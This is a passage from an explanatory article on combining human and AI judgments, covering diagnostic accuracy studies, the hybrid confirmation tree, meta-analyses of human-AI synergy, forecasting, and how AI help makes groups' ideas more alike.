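2. It again gives a diagnosis 1/r points, where r is its place on the list.
3. It multiplies the points by a weight for the accuracy of the source, then adds them up. Each model has its own weight. All physicians share one, because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

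Suppose a doctor and a model have equal weight. The model ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the doctor ranks the clot first and heart failure second. A first place earns 1 point and a second place 0.5, so the clot wins with 1.5 points, ahead of pneumonia with 1 and heart failure with 0.5, even though the model ranked pneumonia first.

Four of the five models beat the average doctor. Adding one doctor still improved every one of them, and groups that combined doctors and models did better than groups of only doctors or only models. A group of doctors gained more from adding either of the two best models than from adding another doctor.

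This worked because doctors and models made different errors. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30 to 38% of those missed cases, most often in first place, and a group of five physicians did in 55 to 65%. Two models were more likely to share a wrong answer than a model and a physician were. Wrong answers tend to be spread across the more than 83,000 possible disorders, while correct answers all name the same one.

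Zöller and colleagues say the gain in accuracy is probably an upper bound on what a clinic could expect, because the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over the common, straightforward ones that doctors usually see. The models are also old. None is newer than June 2024, when a first version of the paper, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, came out.

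### Do doctors still add accuracy?

Co-author Stefan Herzog told the Max Planck Society that the aim was not to replace people with machines. That aim is harder to defend on accuracy alone with newer models. In a study described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), an OpenAI reasoning model outperformed two experienced physicians on real emergency cases when all three were given the same records.

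In most recent trials, doctors see the model's answer and then decide for themselves. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, had 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, diagnose difficult cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. Bentegeac and colleagues also summarise a trial by Everett and others that compared two ways of working with a model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians on multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Their system, CORA, cites medical sources for its answers.

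| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease (right diagnosis in top three) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Everett and others | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Skin disease | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The pattern is the same in each row, though the tasks differ too much to compare one row with another. AI made the doctors better, and the AI alone scored higher still. (The last figure in the table follows from the counts that Chanda and colleagues give, which put CORA right in 644 of 736 decisions.)

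The skin-disease data suggest that the doctors still knew things the model didn't. In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physicians' first answer had been right 48 times, although some of those must have been lucky guesses. After seeing CORA's answer, they kept only 31 of the 48 correct answers. The citations caused much of this loss. Physicians who thought a source supported the wrong answer kept their correct one in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support.

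Doctors can lose accuracy by trusting a model too little as well as by trusting it too much. In the kidney trial, their error was mostly trusting it too little. In 178 answers, the doctors were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but they accepted the correction in only 85.

Experience probably matters as well. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested a medical AI system on 82 difficult hormone-related cases. The system ranked the right diagnosis first in 57% of them, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 66% for the only senior specialist tested. The senior specialist's lead over the system could easily be due to chance.

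Outside medicine, two studies examined how much people and models could gain from each other. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of items, and combining the two raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports more room for improvement. Groups of three people scored 62.5% and a model 65.3%, and someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%. Errors were also less correlated between people and models (0.41) than between two models (0.60). Yet rules for choosing between the human and model answers added little overall, because it is hard to tell in advance which will be right.

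No one appears to have repeated the test of pooling doctors' and models' separate answers using the strongest models of 2026. Physicians may now be able to correct a smaller share of a model's misses than in 2024, or the remaining misses may be exactly the cases where a physician helps.

### Bringing in a second person

Weighting each source by its accuracy requires a record of past cases. Kurvers and others have also developed a simpler rule that works without one, which Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) describe in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI judge a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

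Let h be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all their judgments are independent. The tree reaches the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability ha.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability h(1−a)h.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1−h)ah.

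These add up to h² + 2h(1−h)a. For people who are right 70% of the time, the tree does as follows:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.784 |
| 0.80 | 0.826 |
| 0.95 | 0.889 |
| 1.00 | 0.910 |

With an AI no more accurate than the people, the tree matches a majority vote of three people but takes less of their time. With an AI that is 80% accurate, the tree is more accurate than the AI or any of the people alone. With an AI that is 95% accurate, the tree does worse than the AI alone. Even with a perfect AI, the tree would get 9% of cases wrong, because both people would be wrong and overrule the AI. If a is the AI's accuracy and h is each person's, the tree beats the AI alone only when a is less than h²/(h² + (1−h)²), which here is about 0.845.

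However, the tree needs fewer people than a majority vote. When the AI is 80% accurate, the tree requires a second person in 38% of cases, so it needs 1.38 people per case on average. A majority vote that adds a third person only when the first two disagree needs 2.42.

Real judgments are not independent, because a blurry photograph, for example, is hard for everyone. This narrows the range in which the tree beats the AI. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. It beat a three-person majority in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, but never beat the AI alone. A similar limit applies when people take advice from an AI. According to the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the more their information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability in which the two together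 can outperform either alone.

Hospitals and courts may still want a person to approve every decision, for legal and ethical reasons. For them, the useful comparison is between the tree and the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), with Kurvers again a co-author, compare the two in *Beyond AI advice*. They reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, and paired people who had judged the same case without AI to work out what the tree would have decided. The tree did better than the usual arrangement in every dataset, by 4.45 points in the pooled results. It needed a second person in 22 to 49% of cases.

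The tree's gain came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The tree did better overall because the AIs were right 77% of the time. A hospital might reasonably prefer a doctor who sees the AI's advice if a wrong answer from the AI would be especially dangerous.

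The tree could also use a second person, while an advised person worked alone, so some of the 4.45 points may come from the extra human labour. A fairer comparison would be with two advised people, or with one advised person who can ask a colleague for help.

Only one of the ten datasets involved a language model, ChatGPT 3.5, which judged news headlines correctly 52% of the time. The other AIs were mostly image or text classifiers, much weaker than today's models. For the skin-disease physicians above, the tree's formula gives an accuracy of about 86% if judgments are independent. This is higher than the 82.6% they reached with advice, but lower than the 87.5% CORA reached alone.

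### Falling short of the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found the same shortfall across many tasks. They pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring differences in standard deviations to compare tasks. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. Compared with that same baseline, combining them helped when the people were more accurate than the AI (a gain of 0.46) and hurt when the AI was more accurate (a loss of 0.54).

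Their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents searched the literature and extracted results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes only from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. The agents may have made mistakes, and the human checks on them were small, but the result closely matches the earlier one, which came from almost entirely different studies.

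These averages do not contradict the diagnosis study. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Zöller and colleagues kept the human and AI judgments separate and combined them with a formula, so no one had to decide whether to trust the model.

People might also learn when to trust an AI if experiments showed them the right answers. Kurvers and Burton co-wrote a reanalysis of the 2024 data, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026). Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Results tended to be better in those conditions, particularly when the AI also provided explanations. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss. No experiment had varied the feedback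 itself, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. But a doctor who never learns how a case turned out has little chance of finding out when the AI is unreliable.

How people use a model may matter as much as whether they have one. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, asked people in Berkeley to estimate the probabilities of real events that people were also betting on at Polymarket, a prediction market. Ming used the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. On Ming's scale, zero is perfect and someone who always says 50% scores 25.

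| Who made the forecasts | Average error |
|---|---|
| 35 people without AI | 14.7 |
| 24 people who mostly adopted the model's answer | 10.4 |
| 9 people who used the model to confirm their own guess | 31.7 |
| 9 people who went back and forth with the model | 3.8 |
| Models alone | 5.5 |
| Polymarket | 3.5 |

The 42 people with a model averaged about 13.6, hardly better than people without one and far worse than the models alone. The nine who went back and forth with the model did very well. Their average was slightly worse than the market's, although Ming states that they matched or exceeded it. Those who only wanted confirmation would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

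This is a pilot study, and Ming sorted people by style only after the fact. The successful nine also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning, so they may have been good forecasters already. The result doesn't show that other people could do as well by copying their style.

### Searching for a word together

The clearest case of a mixed group beating both all-human and all-model groups comes from a word-guessing game in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026). Players looked for a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess saw a score for how close it was in meaning. Ten players took turns, with ten guesses each, and each new player saw the previous player's best guess. Some games had only people, some only copies of the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some a random mixture of the two.

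Mixed groups scored highest overall, averaging 88 points against 65 for the model alone. They led early on, but the all-human groups had caught up by the last two rounds. In games without people, the models tended to get stuck, staying close to the previous best guess in 99% of rounds even when that guess was poor. Only 37% of their words were unique within a game, compared with 58% in mixed groups. People guessed further from the previous best, which gave the models better places to search.

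Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 helped too, but only brought the score to 73. Changing the instructions or making the models' output more random didn't close the gap either. But people were better than the model at this game, and that is when Vaccaro and colleagues found gains from combining the two. A model that searched more widely might leave people with less to add. A guessing game that gives a score after every word is also very different from inventing a product.

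### Better ideas that are more alike

Real brainstorming has no hidden answer, so researchers ask people to rate the ideas and use software to measure how similar they are. A group's ideas can get higher ratings while becoming more alike. Members can't see this loss of idea diversity from their own lists, because it depends on how much the ideas differ across the whole group.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares product ideas written by language models with ideas written by people. The models' ideas were better on average and seven times as likely to be among the best 10%. They were also more similar to one another, by an amount that ranged from small to very large depending on the study and the measure. This comparison doesn't establish what happens when people use a model.

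Berger and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 and 2025 to support the view that language models can help individuals generate ideas faster while making different people's ideas more alike. In one of these studies, a creative-writing experiment by Doshi and Hauser, AI help improved individual work but reduced variety across the group.

For example, suppose ten people each propose a way to make commuting more pleasant. Alone, they produce ten different ideas, several of them poor. With a chatbot, each gets a polished idea, but six of them get some version of the same app, so the group has only five different ideas. All ten may still be pleased with the help, because each sees only their own improvement.

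Whether the group is worse off depends on what it needs. A company usually wants one excellent idea, and the best of many varied ideas is likely to be better than the best of a few. If ratings follow a bell curve, the best of ten unrelated ideas is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.16 for the best of five and 0.85 for the best of three. Suppose a model raises the average idea by half a standard deviation but makes the ten ideas more alike. If they are only as varied as five unrelated ideas, the best is on average 1.66 standard deviations above the original mean, and the company still gains. If they are only as varied as three, that figure falls to 1.35, and the company would have done better without the model.

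The sevenfold advantage among top ideas suggests that, for a company looking for a single product, higher quality currently outweighs the loss of variety. The loss matters more if the company's competitors all ask the same model, or in a scientific field, which needs people to pursue different ideas at the same time.

Some of the sameness comes from how people use the models. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) hypothesizes that a group's ideas stay more varied if people do the main creative work and the model only asks questions or makes suggestions. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing a model's instructions can make its ideas much more varied. With ordinary instructions, a model's 830 ideas covered 85 distinct combinations of categories. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 152, and also asking it to answer in the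 roles of many different ordinary people raised it to 240. Step-by-step instructions did not widen the range of people's own ideas.
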